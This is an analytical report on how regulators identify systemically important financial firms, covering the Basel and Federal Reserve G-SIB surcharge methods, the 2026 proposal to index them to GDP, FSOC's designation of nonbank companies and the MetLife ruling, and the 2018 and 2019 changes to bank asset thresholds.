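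Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's extra capital requirement will rise from 1.5 to 2 percent and Mitsubishi UFJ's will fall to 1 percent. Under the FSB's rules, a bank whose requirement rises has until the January fourteen months after the list is published to meet it, which for BNP Paribas means January 2028. This gives the bank time to raise capital or shrink the activity that pushed up its score. A bank whose requirement falls gets relief at once unless its national authority delays it.

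### The Federal Reserve's second calculation

Under the Fed's rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a US bank holding company is a G-SIB if its method 1 score, which is based on the Basel indicators, is at least 130. The Fed then calculates a second score for each G-SIB, using method 2, and the bank must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. Method 2 can therefore raise a bank's surcharge, but it doesn't affect whether the bank is a G-SIB.

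The Fed's own method replaces Basel's substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money that a bank borrows for short periods from financial firms and other large lenders. These lenders can refuse to renew their loans within days, as many did in 2008, which can force the bank to sell assets in a hurry.

Reliance on short-term wholesale funding makes a bank both more likely to fail and more damaging when it does. The Basel Committee tried to keep the probability of failure out of its score, while the Fed's method partly includes it. This makes the Fed's surcharge harder to interpret as a measure of damage. But if the surcharge is meant to reduce expected losses, it makes sense to count a weakness that had just brought down several large firms.

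The second difference is that, for the other four categories, the Fed multiplies a bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients from its 2015 rule, instead of dividing them by the current total for the world's banks. This works like dividing by the world total from a fixed year. One practical advantage is that a bank can calculate this part of its score from its own books, without waiting for other banks' figures.

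The Fed's method sets the surcharge for most American G-SIBs, as the Office of Financial Research had already found in 2017. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, December 2026) reported that six US banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel standard, and that the gap was the widest on record. Keeping the Basel calculation still matters for custodian banks. About two thirds of State Street's 2015 score came from substitutability, the category that the Fed's method leaves out.

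### What happens to each score when all banks grow

Suppose that a bank accounts for 3 percent of the world total on every indicator in 2013 and still does in 2024. Its Basel score is 300 in both years. Now suppose that a regulator had fixed the coefficients at the end of 2013 so that the bank also started with 300 points under that method. The Basel Committee's world totals show where it would have ended up in the four categories that the Fed keeps:

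| Category | Average growth in world totals, end-2013 to end-2024 | Score from world shares | Score from fixed coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 300 | 508 |
| Cross-border activity | 61% | 300 | 484 |
| Interconnectedness | 58% | 300 | 475 |
| Complexity | 24% | 300 | 373 |
| Average | 53% | 300 | 460 |

Under the Basel buckets, a score of 460 instead of 300 would raise the bank's requirement from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, even though its place among the world's banks had not changed. This example illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any American bank. The totals are in euros, so part of the growth comes from the dollar's rise against the euro. Another part comes from the insurance subsidiaries that the Committee began to include at the end of 2021.

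World shares have the opposite weakness. The shares on any one indicator always add up to 100 percent, so the Basel score can rank banks but cannot show whether banking as a whole has become more dangerous. If every bank doubled its exposures while the economy stood still, every score would stay the same, even though a failure would now do more damage relative to the economy. A fixed coefficient would register the growth. A fixed asset threshold would too, which is one advantage of using it.

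A bank's world share can also rise because of what other banks do. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2017, over-the-counter derivatives across the sample fell from €640 trillion to €503 trillion. If a bank had started with 3 percent of the total and kept the same amount, its score on this indicator would have risen from 300 to 382. Its managers could not have predicted the rise from their own plans, and the losses its failure would impose on its trading partners need not have grown. One could still defend the higher score, since the bank had become a more important dealer in a smaller market.

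Exchange rates have a similar effect. The Committee converts every bank's figures into euros, so a stronger dollar increases the shares of American banks and reduces those of other banks. Correcting one bank's data also changes the scores of all the others, because that bank's figures are part of the totals.

### The March 2026 proposal to index the surcharge

In March 2026 the Fed proposed to correct the drift in its method by tying several factors in the calculation to nominal GDP, the value of everything the US economy produces at current prices. It would adjust the factors every year using a three-year moving average, to limit the effect of a single year's boom or slump. If the average rose by 5 percent, a bank that had also grown by 5 percent would keep roughly the same score, while the score of a bank that had grown by 10 percent would still rise.

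Fed governor Christopher Waller made the case for this on the day of the proposal, writing in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026) that the "absolute nominal size of a bank is not relevant". In 1930 the largest bank in the world was Bank of America, with $6 billion in assets, which would make it a community bank today. Banks grow as prices rise. They also grow as the economy produces more, because they finance much of that production. In Waller's view, a bank that grows at the same rate as the economy has not become more important, and its capital requirement should not increase.

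The proposal also asked for comment on using a consumer price index, CPI-W, which tracks what urban wage earners and clerical workers pay. Waller opposed this. About half of that index reflects housing, transportation and food, and Waller saw no reason why those prices should determine a bank's capital. The index also does not reflect growth in output. If prices rise by 2 percent a year and nominal GDP by 4 percent, a bank that starts with a score of 300 and grows as fast as the economy would score about 364 after ten years under price indexing, but still 300 under GDP indexing.

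Waller's argument is convincing for overall size but less so for the rest of the score. Indexing to GDP would overcome the main objection to world shares, because scores would rise if the banking system outgrew the economy. But the world totals for complexity grew by 24 percent while total exposures grew by 69 percent, so a single index cannot hold every category steady. Indexing everything to GDP would probably let the complexity part of the score shrink over time, even for a bank that kept its share of the world's derivatives. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the danger from derivatives is proportional to the size of the economy or to the size of the derivatives market, which Waller does not address in his statement.

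The Fed could index the factors from now on and leave the existing surcharges alone, or it could also reverse some of the drift since 2015, as Waller said the proposal would do. The argument for indexing also supports the reversal, because if growth in line with the economy should not raise a bank's surcharge, it should not have raised it before. But reversing past drift would lower capital requirements today, whereas indexing alone would only slow future increases. Someone who thinks that the 2015 requirements were too low could accept the logic of indexing and still oppose the reduction. The American Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from similar changes to the asset thresholds, supports the broader move to GDP indexing (Mondres 2026, *End the static around bank asset thresholds*).

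The largest banks disagreed with one another about another part of the proposal. The Fed proposed to stop dividing a bank's short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets when calculating the funding component. Volkova reported in *Clash of titans* (June 2026) that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it.

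An invented example suggests why they split this way. One bank has $400 billion of short-term funding and $1,600 billion of risk-weighted assets, and a smaller bank has $250 billion and $500 billion. Short-term funding equals 25 percent of risk-weighted assets at the larger bank and 50 percent at the smaller one. In dollars, though, the larger bank has 1.6 times as much of the funding that worries the Fed. JPMorgan and Bank of America probably have the most to lose from a switch to dollar amounts because they are far larger than the other two. Their size scores were 394 and 354 at the end of 2015, against 170 for Goldman Sachs and 140 for Morgan Stanley.

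The ratio of funding to risk-weighted assets is a better measure of how exposed a bank is to a run, while the amount of funding is a better measure of how much other firms would suffer from one. The surcharge is supposed to reflect that damage, so the amount seems the better fit. Under the ratio, a bank that swaps risky loans for safe bonds raises its funding score, because the swap reduces its risk-weighted assets. Using the amount would also end this perverse effect. However, the amount tends to grow with the bank, so the component would overlap more with the size category and add less information.

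The rule was not final in early December 2026. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed would finish the surcharge framework shortly, but she gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). She expected a vote before the end of the year on the wider package of bank capital rules that the Fed had proposed at the same time (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

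## 2012 to 2026: designating nonbank financial companies one by one

The $50 billion line and the G-SIB score apply to banking groups, but some of the firms at the center of the 2008 crisis were in other businesses. AIG was mainly an insurer, and Lehman Brothers was a securities firm. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate nonbank financial companies individually instead of setting a threshold for them. A designated company comes under Fed supervision and enhanced prudential standards. FSOC has designated four companies, and none has been on the list since October 2018.

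A company is eligible for designation if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets. FSOC must then find that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or that its size, links to other firms or mix of activities could do so even without distress. Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to consider, including debt, off-balance-sheet exposures and reliance on short-term funding, but set no weights or cutoffs.

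### The process FSOC set up in 2012

FSOC filled the gap with *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), a rule with guidance attached. The process had three stages, and the first was a numerical screen. A company went on to Stage 2 if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met at least one of five other tests:

- Outstanding credit default swaps on the company, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults, covered at least $30 billion of debt.
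- It owed at least $3.5 billion on derivatives.
- Its total debt was at least $20 billion.
- Its assets were at least 15 times its equity.
- Its debt due within a year equaled at least 10 percent of its assets.

The asset threshold was $50 billion, the same as for banks, but a nonbank that met the screening criteria faced only further review. FSOC argued that this avoided any cliff effect. It also kept the right to review companies that didn't meet the criteria, partly because it had little data on hedge funds and private equity firms. A company therefore couldn't rule out a review by keeping its assets at $49 billion.

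FSOC considered weighting the measures by importance, as the Basel Committee does, but decided that fixed thresholds were easier to apply and needed fewer subjective assumptions. It tested the thresholds against companies that got into trouble in 2007 and 2008, though the final levels still rested on its members' judgment. Many commenters wanted the dollar figures to rise automatically with inflation or economic growth. FSOC refused because an indexed figure might stop indicating danger. It promised instead to review the figures at least every five years.

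In Stage 2, staff on loan from FSOC's member agencies studied the remaining companies, mainly using public information and regulators' files. At first, a company learned it was under review only if it reached Stage 3, when it could submit its own evidence. FSOC then voted on a proposed designation, offered the company a hearing, and voted again. Both votes needed a two-thirds majority. A designated company could sue in federal court, where the judge could ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". That test normally favors the agency, since a judge may not overturn a decision merely because another would have been better.

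### How the four companies left the list

| Company | Designated | Left the list | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after the company sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best example in favor of designation. It had more than $500 billion in assets at the end of 2012 and relied heavily on commercial paper, short-term debt that investors can decline to renew. In April 2015 General Electric announced it would get rid of most of the business. It sold property loans and buildings to Wells Fargo and Blackstone, sold its US online deposits to Goldman Sachs, and spun off Synchrony, which issues store credit cards. By early 2016 GE Capital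 had less than half its former assets, far less short-term debt and no US bank.

GE Capital was still about five times as large as the Stage 1 asset threshold when FSOC released it from designation. A rule based on size alone would have kept it designated, even though it had shed much of what made it dangerous. Designation was probably only part of the reason for that change, because General Electric also wanted investors to value it as an industrial company.

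The two insurers that FSOC released had changed much less. AIG had shrunk to about half its pre-crisis size, but mostly before FSOC designated it. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2016, its assets fell by only about a tenth, to roughly $500 billion. FSOC also pointed to AIG's lower debt and smaller derivatives positions, and voted six to three to release it. Prudential had grown, from about $710 billion in assets at the end of 2012 to about $830 billion at the end of 2017. FSOC released it mainly because a new analysis found less danger if policyholders rushed to withdraw money and Prudential had to sell assets as a result. In *The Last SIFI* (2018), the law professor Jeremy Kress attacked that decision as unwise and illegal.

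### The MetLife judgment

MetLife sued FSOC in January 2015. In March 2016, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer accepted that the company was eligible for designation but rescinded FSOC's decision to designate it.

Collyer's first objection was that FSOC had declined to assess how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. In its 2012 guidance, FSOC had sorted its analysis into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) were for judging how much damage a company's distress would do, and the other three (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny) were for judging how vulnerable the company was to distress. But when FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six to judge damage. Collyer held that FSOC had promised in its guidance to assess vulnerability to distress and could not drop that assessment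 without admitting the change and giving reasons, though she did not hold that the Dodd-Frank Act required it.

Collyer found that FSOC had also departed from its guidance in how it assessed the damage. The guidance required a threat to financial stability to be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC had added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without estimating how much they would actually lose, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, FSOC noted that holders of $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses". It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, arguing that creditors who seized and sold the collateral could push down prices and hurt others. That can happen, but FSOC didn't estimate the size of that effect either.

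The third objection was that FSOC had not weighed what designation would cost MetLife, which FSOC maintained the law did not require. Nine months earlier, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had ruled that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" could not ignore cost. Collyer applied the same reasoning to the Dodd-Frank Act, which tells FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. She treated cost as related to risk because MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in compliance costs could weaken the company, and FSOC had never answered that argument.

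FSOC could have met the first two objections by amending its guidance or following it. The ruling on cost was a bigger obstacle because the court based it on the statute. The Fed had not yet written any standards for designated insurers, so FSOC would have had to estimate the cost of rules that did not exist.

The benefit is no easier to estimate. Suppose that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and that Fed supervision would halve its chance of failing. Supervision would prevent an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year if the chance of failure without it were 1 percent a year, but only $250 million if that chance were 0.1 percent. Large insurers fail so rarely that an analyst could defend either probability, so the estimate would be an obvious target for a company that wanted to sue. Credit ratings would not show which probability was right, since AIG kept a rating in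 the AA range until the day before its rescue.

On appeal, FSOC argued in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the law allowed for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that its guidance had never committed it to assessing the likelihood of distress. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, filed a supporting brief arguing that FSOC should ask whether distress at MetLife could threaten the system. The Basel Committee takes the same approach to G-SIBs. FSOC's position is stronger as policy than as a reading of its own guidance. Collyer's reading seems more natural, since FSOC had written that companies with certain weaknesses were "more likely to be more vulnerable" to distress.

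No higher court decided the question, because FSOC dropped the appeal in January 2018, after the change of administration. The judgment does not bind other judges, but any newly designated company could sue in the same court and cite it. FSOC had also asked Collyer to defer to its reading of the law on costs. That argument is weaker now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

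### Regulating firms or regulating activities

The alternative to designating companies is to regulate risky activities no matter who carries them out. A rule on borrowing against securities, for example, could cover every insurer, fund and broker that borrows this way. No company would be singled out, and none could escape the rule by splitting itself into smaller firms. Such rules can also deal with dangers that no single firm creates. In March 2020 investors pulled money out of many money market funds at once, and the Fed had to intervene even though no fund was large enough to have caused the trouble alone.

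Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz answered in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) that the two approaches complement each other and that neither can replace the other. Their main concern is that a firm's failure can do damage that none of its activities would do alone. In 2008, for example, AIG had to find cash for the buyers of its credit default swaps while firms that had borrowed securities from its insurance subsidiaries wanted their cash collateral back. Separate rules for swaps and for securities lending might have reduced each problem, but someone still had to look at the whole company to see that both could use up its cash at the same time. Capital requirements and living wills also have to apply to a firm, since an activity has no balance sheet and cannot go bankrupt.

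Kress and his coauthors also argue that the United States is a particularly bad place to rely on activity rules alone, because its financial regulation is divided among several federal agencies and the states supervise insurers. FSOC can recommend that another regulator restrict an activity but generally cannot make it do so.

The argument for keeping both tools is persuasive. Writing to a company's regulator is less burdensome than designating the company, so it is worth trying first if it has a real chance of working. But if FSOC must finish addressing risky activities before it can consider a company, a slow or unwilling regulator can delay the decision while the risk grows.

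### The guidance changes in 2019, 2023 and 2026

FSOC adopted this order of priority in December 2019, during the first Trump administration. It also dropped the Stage 1 screen, so the $50 billion figure disappeared from the process. Under the Biden administration it replaced the 2019 text with *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which took effect in January 2024. In March 2026, during the second Trump administration, FSOC (2026) proposed to restore most of the 2019 approach. The main differences are these:

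| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC try activity-based remedies first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it assess the likelihood of distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it weigh costs against benefits? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat to stability? | An impairment that could do "severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's support for economic activity | Same as in 2019 |

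The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects the proposed cost-benefit test with the MetLife judgment. If Collyer's reasoning on costs is right, FSOC would probably need such a test whatever its guidance says, so the 2023 version left future designations vulnerable to legal challenge. The 2026 version would make designations harder to make but easier to defend in court.

The proposal also has new elements. FSOC would treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as potential risks to financial stability. In some cases it would notify an existing regulator of a risk in writing and request a written reply by a set date. Before designating a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. This last step could be useful, because a company might then make the kind of changes GE Capital made without first being designated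 for three years.

Companies that might face designation welcomed the plan. The Investment Adviser Association and other trade groups argued in *IAA and Trades Support Proposed Interpretive Guidance* that designation should be "a tool of last resort". Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) that the change would make it "all but impossible" for the Fed to bring such companies under its supervision.

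The proposal was not final in early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applied. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of FSOC's July 15 meeting, members heard a summary of the public comments and planned to keep working on a final text. At the September 29 meeting, they approved a budget and the previous meeting's minutes, according to the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

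### Fourteen years of case-by-case decisions

Designating companies one by one let FSOC consider what each company did and release GE Capital when its activities changed, but the process was slow. Congress created the power in July 2010, and FSOC adopted its rule in April 2012. The U.S. Treasury announced then that FSOC would try to make its first designations that year, but it did not make them until July 2013. MetLife's case took another 17 months from the first notice to the final vote, and the designation then lasted 15 months. According to FSOC's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016), MetLife met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages, and FSOC explained its decision in a 341-page document.

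The Fed did not issue stricter standards for GE Capital until July 2015, two years after the company's designation and less than a year before FSOC lifted it. It proposed standards for designated insurers in 2016 but had not completed them when Prudential left the list. In the meantime, Fed examiners supervised the insurers, and AIG and Prudential had to write living wills. But the capital and liquidity rules meant to make these companies safer never took effect for any of the three.

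The power also depends on who sits on FSOC, where the president's appointees hold most of the votes. FSOC's members approved the 2023 guidance unanimously, as JD Supra reported. After the administration changed, and with the law unchanged, they voted unanimously to publish a proposal that would undo that guidance (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

FSOC designated no companies even under the guidance that was more favorable to designation. The inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators examined the period from December 2019 to July 2024 in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). They found that FSOC's committee on designations, which was supposed to meet every quarter, did not meet once in that time. FSOC explained that it had selected no company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. The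 auditors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the committee's charter to require meetings only when a company was under in-depth review.

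## 2015 to 2019: size is tested against the score, and Congress raises the line

By the time S. 2155 became law in May 2018, economists had tested how well a bank's size indicates its systemic importance. Large American banks report the indicators used to calculate the G-SIB score on a public form, so anyone can compare a bank's score with its size. Size accounted for between about a fifth and about nine tenths of the variation in scores, depending on which banks the economists included.

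### Two regressions with different answers

Joseph Haubrich and Charlotte DeKoning reported the higher figure in 2017, in the Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk*. They used regression to fit a straight line relating banks' scores to their total exposures, the measure of size. Exposures accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in scores. On that line, a bank with $1 trillion in exposures would score 147, just above the G-SIB cutoff of 130, and one with $2 trillion would score 294. Their published statistics imply a little over 100 observations, about three times the number of American companies that reported for 2015, so the data probably cover several years or include foreign banks.

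Haubrich and DeKoning also used principal component analysis to look for one hidden factor behind many measurements. The factor they found accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in scores and had a 96 percent correlation with exposures.

Size and the score agree partly because of how the score is built. Exposures make up a fifth of it, and the other indicators are also amounts, such as total payments or total derivatives. A bank that doubled everything it did would roughly double its score, so the biggest banks could be expected to score highest.

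In March 2018 the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz published a similar regression in *Size is Overrated*, a post on their blog, Money and Banking. They used total assets, the measure in the law, for 40 bank holding companies at the end of 2016. Assets accounted for 87 percent of the variation in scores across all 40 companies, but only 22 percent across the 34 with less than $500 billion. The other six each had more than $800 billion.

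Both results can be right because the percentage compares the fitted line's errors with the total spread of the scores, and the six largest banks create most of that spread. Labonte and Perkins's end-2015 figures for 34 companies show the same pattern. Assets account for about 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 34, but only about 32 percent among the 28 with less than $500 billion. The total variation, measured by squared distances from the average, is 13 times as large with the six largest banks as without them, so errors that look small in the full sample can be very large for a mid-sized bank.

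On those figures, the best-fitting line for all 34 companies is typically off by about 44 points, which is more than the entire score of 24 of them. The line predicts a score of 44 for State Street, which had 148, and 61 for Capital One, which had 20. Size is a weak guide to the score throughout the smaller 28. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, the two big custodians, are the obvious outliers in that group, but leaving them out raises the 32 percent only to 34.

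This matters because every threshold Congress seriously considered fell within this group. Size easily separates the six largest banks from the rest, but nobody was proposing to exempt those six from the stricter rules.

### Smaller banks with higher scores

Northern Trust is the clearest mismatch between size and score in the figures from the Office of Financial Research. At the end of 2015 it had less than $150 billion in assets and scored 56. U.S. Bancorp, PNC and Capital One each had more than $250 billion and scored 41, 34 and 20 respectively. Northern Trust is a custodian like State Street, and about 40 of its points came from custody and payments. The American arms of HSBC and TD were similar in size but scored 44 and 18 respectively.

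The office concluded that regulators should use a modified version of the score to decide which banks below the G-SIB level need stricter rules. European regulators were already doing this, which shows that a score can work in practice for far more than a few dozen global banks. By April 2016 they had identified 173 banks as "other systemically important institutions" and required 131 of them to hold extra capital.

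However, these comparisons assume that the score, which regulators devised, accurately measures the harm a bank's failure would do. Haubrich and DeKoning said their conclusion held only to the extent that the scores "are an accurate measure". Even if assets account for 22 percent of the variation in mid-sized banks' scores, they could account for much more, or less, of the variation in the harm those banks' failures would do.

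Other yardsticks rank the mid-sized banks differently. Researchers at the Office of Financial Research built a contagion index, which estimates how far losses at a failed bank could spill over to other financial firms:

contagion index = financial connectivity × net worth × (outside leverage − 1)

Connectivity is the share of the bank's debts that other financial firms hold. Outside leverage is the bank's claims on everyone outside the financial system, divided by its net worth. If a bank has $10 billion in net worth and $100 billion in claims outside the financial system, its outside leverage is 10. If other financial firms hold 20 percent of its debts, its index is 0.2 × $10 billion × (10 − 1), or $18 billion.

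Northern Trust ranked 9th of 33 companies on the G-SIB score but 23rd on the contagion index. Citizens Financial, a regional lender, ranked 30th on the score and 13th on the index. The office also compared three measures that use stock prices or other market data. These generally confirmed that the eight American G-SIBs were important, but some placed regional banks such as PNC or BB&T above a G-SIB. Market measures are also unlikely to show that a bank provides a service nobody else offers.

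The government's rescue spending in 2007 to 2009 is closer to an observed outcome, but the comparison is inconclusive. Among 27 bank holding companies, Ally received the fifth-largest amount but ranked 17th on the 2015 score, while State Street ranked 20th in rescue money and 8th on the score. But the amount a bank received depended partly on how close it came to failing, which the score deliberately leaves out, and banks had changed by 2015.

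The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), the rule that put the 2018 law into effect, describes how Federal Reserve staff estimated the economic damage from bank failures. The staff related the deposits of failed banks to economic growth over almost six decades. They estimated that stress at one bank with $100 billion in deposits would cut quarterly growth by about 107 percent, while stress at five banks with $20 billion each would cut it by about 22 percent. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 percent, growth would fall to about −0.1 percent in the first case and 1.6 percent in the second.

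If the estimate is right, the failure of one large bank does about five times as much damage as the failure of five small banks with the same total deposits. That is a strong argument for treating large banks differently. But very large banks rarely fail, and recessions cause bank failures as well as result from them. One commenter objected that the staff had not controlled enough for other economic factors. The estimate also does not particularly support a line at $250 billion, since a bank with $100 billion in deposits could be well below it.

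### The argument for a cutoff of 52

A size line's performance also depends on where the score's cutoff belongs. Passmore and von Hafften (2017), the two Federal Reserve researchers who had proposed a cutoff of 52 instead of 130, explained their reasoning in *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?* They started from the principle of equal expected losses, which the Basel Committee applies by comparing each G-SIB with a "reference bank", the most important bank that governments would be willing to let fail.

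If damage is proportional to the score and the reference bank scores 130, a bank with 260 points should be half as likely to fail as it would be without the extra capital. If the reference bank scores 52, the same bank should be a fifth as likely to fail.

Passmore and von Hafften assumed that the score is right on average but may be wrong for any one bank. They estimated the likely error from the market's valuation of banks' systemic importance. They then lowered the cutoff to 52, where they were 95 percent confident that it would catch every true G-SIB. In their most pessimistic version the cutoff is 16, the lowest score in the Basel sample, because governments had rescued even smaller banks in 2007 to 2009. Under their best estimate, a bank that scored between 52 and 129 would need extra capital of 2.25 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or 4 percent if it relied heavily on short-term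 funding, while the Basel rules required no extra capital from such a bank.

The choice of 52 protects against missing a dangerous bank but not against including a harmless one, so it reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse and doesn't identify a point at which banks become dangerous. The researchers also assumed that the goal was to avoid all rescues, and left out the lending that might be lost if banks held more capital. In the journal version, Passmore and von Hafften (2019) still concluded that the Basel framework excluded too many banks. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz calculated that cutoffs between 52 and 16 would have covered 12 to 22 of the 40 companies they examined, instead of 8.

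The asset lines can be graded against all three cutoffs. The table covers the 26 American groups with assets above $50 billion in June 2017 and uses their scores from the end of 2015. CIT had no score and is treated as not systemically important because it was the smallest.

| Asset line | Groups covered | Mistakes if 130 is the right cutoff | Mistakes if 52 is right | Mistakes if 16 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
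| $50 billion | 26 | 18 too many | 17 too many | 14 too many |
| $100 billion | 22 | 14 too many | 13 too many | 10 too many |
| $250 billion | 10 | 3 too many, 1 missed | 3 too many, 2 missed | 2 missed |

The $250 billion line does better here than the 22 percent figure suggests. Size ranks mid-sized banks badly, but the line only has to put each bank on the correct side. It missed only State Street and, at the lower score cutoffs, Northern Trust. It would have missed more banks if the score cutoff were slightly lower, since American Express scored 15 and BB&T 14. The table also leaves out foreign banks, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz found that the American arms of Deutsche Bank, Barclays and Credit Suisse had substantial scores with less than $250 billion in assets.

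Their strongest objection to the higher line was that IndyMac, Countrywide, National City and GMAC (which became Ally) all collapsed in 2008 with assets well below $250 billion, and each made the crisis worse because capital was already scarce everywhere. The damage from a failure depends on when it happens and what else is failing, and neither assets nor the G-SIB score can measure either. If mid-sized banks are most dangerous when many are weak at once, it makes little sense to exempt them all because each looks harmless alone.

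### What the 2018 law changed

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155) kept the enhanced prudential standards automatic only for G-SIBs and for companies with at least $250 billion in total consolidated assets. For companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion, the Fed must run "periodic" stress tests instead of annual ones and may apply the other standards. Smaller companies are exempt, except that publicly traded ones with at least $50 billion must still have a risk committee.

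Of the 26 American groups above $50 billion in June 2017, ten were large enough for automatic coverage, and State Street remained covered as a G-SIB. Another eleven fell into the middle band, and the law released the remaining four: Discover, Comerica, Zions and CIT.

The G-SIB clause corrected the $250 billion line's most obvious mistake, which was omitting State Street. Congress used the score to add banks below the line but not to exempt any above it, such as Capital One.

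Economic growth explains only a small part of the increase. Nominal US GDP was about $15 trillion in 2010 and $20.6 trillion in 2018, so the line rose from about 0.33 percent of GDP to about 1.2 percent, a 3.6-fold increase. A line that kept pace with GDP would have risen only to about $69 billion. On the 2017 figures, that would have released two American groups, Zions and CIT.

Even the $100 billion floor of the middle band was about 0.49 percent of GDP, well above the 2010 level. Congress was correcting what many of its members, and Barney Frank, saw as a mistake in the original number. The scores support that view for the banks nearest $50 billion, which all scored very low, but are much less clear about how to treat a bank with $200 billion.

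### Who has to make the case in the middle band

Under the 2018 law, most standards apply to a bank in the middle band only if the Fed decides to apply them. The Fed must first take into account the bank's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, activities, size and any other risk-related factors it considers appropriate. It must also determine that the standard is appropriate either to prevent or mitigate risks to the country's financial stability or to promote the bank's own "safety and soundness". The second purpose makes the Fed's task easier than FSOC's was with MetLife, because the Fed does not have to find that a bank's distress could threaten the financial system.

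Cecchetti and Schoenholtz wanted the opposite default. In their Money and Banking post, they backed a proposal by the law professor Kathryn Judge to keep the banks in this band under strict rules unless they could show that they were safe. A bank could do this with risk indicators agreed in advance, which would give it a reason to reduce its risk in ways that outsiders could check. The Fed would also face fewer lawsuits, since it would not have to prove that a particular bank was dangerous. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz feared that courts would otherwise demand a cost-benefit analysis for each bank, as the court had in MetLife's case.

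The obvious argument for the law's default is that most of the banks it covers look harmless. Excluding State Street, ten of the eleven American groups in the middle band scored 15 or less. Judge's plan would have required all ten to apply for release, probably at some expense, in order to keep strict rules on Northern Trust. The regulator can also compare banks because it has data on all of them, while each bank mainly knows its own books.

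The default would matter less if everyone could agree on the indicators in advance, because the Fed could write them into a formula and neither side would have to prove anything. It matters most when the evidence is unclear or the regulator does nothing. Under the 2018 law, inaction leaves a bank exempt from most of the rules, while under Judge's plan it would leave the bank covered. FSOC's record with nonbanks suggests that long periods of inaction are realistic. A cautious lawmaker should prefer Judge's default if missing a dangerous bank is much worse than burdening a safe one, and the 2018 law's default if the two mistakes are closer in harm.

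In October 2018, the Fed proposed a rule that covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, which avoided making the case bank by bank. Some commenters argued that Congress had not required the Fed to relax anything for these banks. Others argued that Congress had meant to exempt banks below $250 billion from most of the standards, and that the Fed could not cover a bank that met no risk indicator except size. The Fed answered that the law lists size among the factors to consider and allows it to act on a whole class of banks.

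This seems a fair reading of the text, and it spared the Fed a series of cases like MetLife's. But it meant that assets alone could again bring a bank under enhanced standards, at $100 billion instead of $50 billion, though the standards at that level were lighter. The Fed's board adopted the rule on October 10, 2019, by four votes to one. SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms and banks, reports in its summary *Federal Reserve Open Meeting on Tailoring and Resolution Planning* (2019) that Governor Lael Brainard dissented because the changes went further than Congress had required and weakened important capital and liquidity rules.

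### The four categories of 2019

The rule sorts large banks into tailoring categories, with the strictest standards in Category I:

| Category | Total assets | Other ways in | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No separate size line | A G-SIB score of at least 130 | G-SIB capital surcharge, annual stress tests by the Fed and by the bank, strictest liquidity rules |
| II | $700 billion | $75 billion in cross-border activity | Annual stress tests by the Fed and by the bank, strictest liquidity rules |
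| III | $250 billion | $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Annual stress test by the Fed; the bank publishes its own test every other year |
| IV | $100 billion | None | Stress test by the Fed every other year, lighter liquidity requirements |

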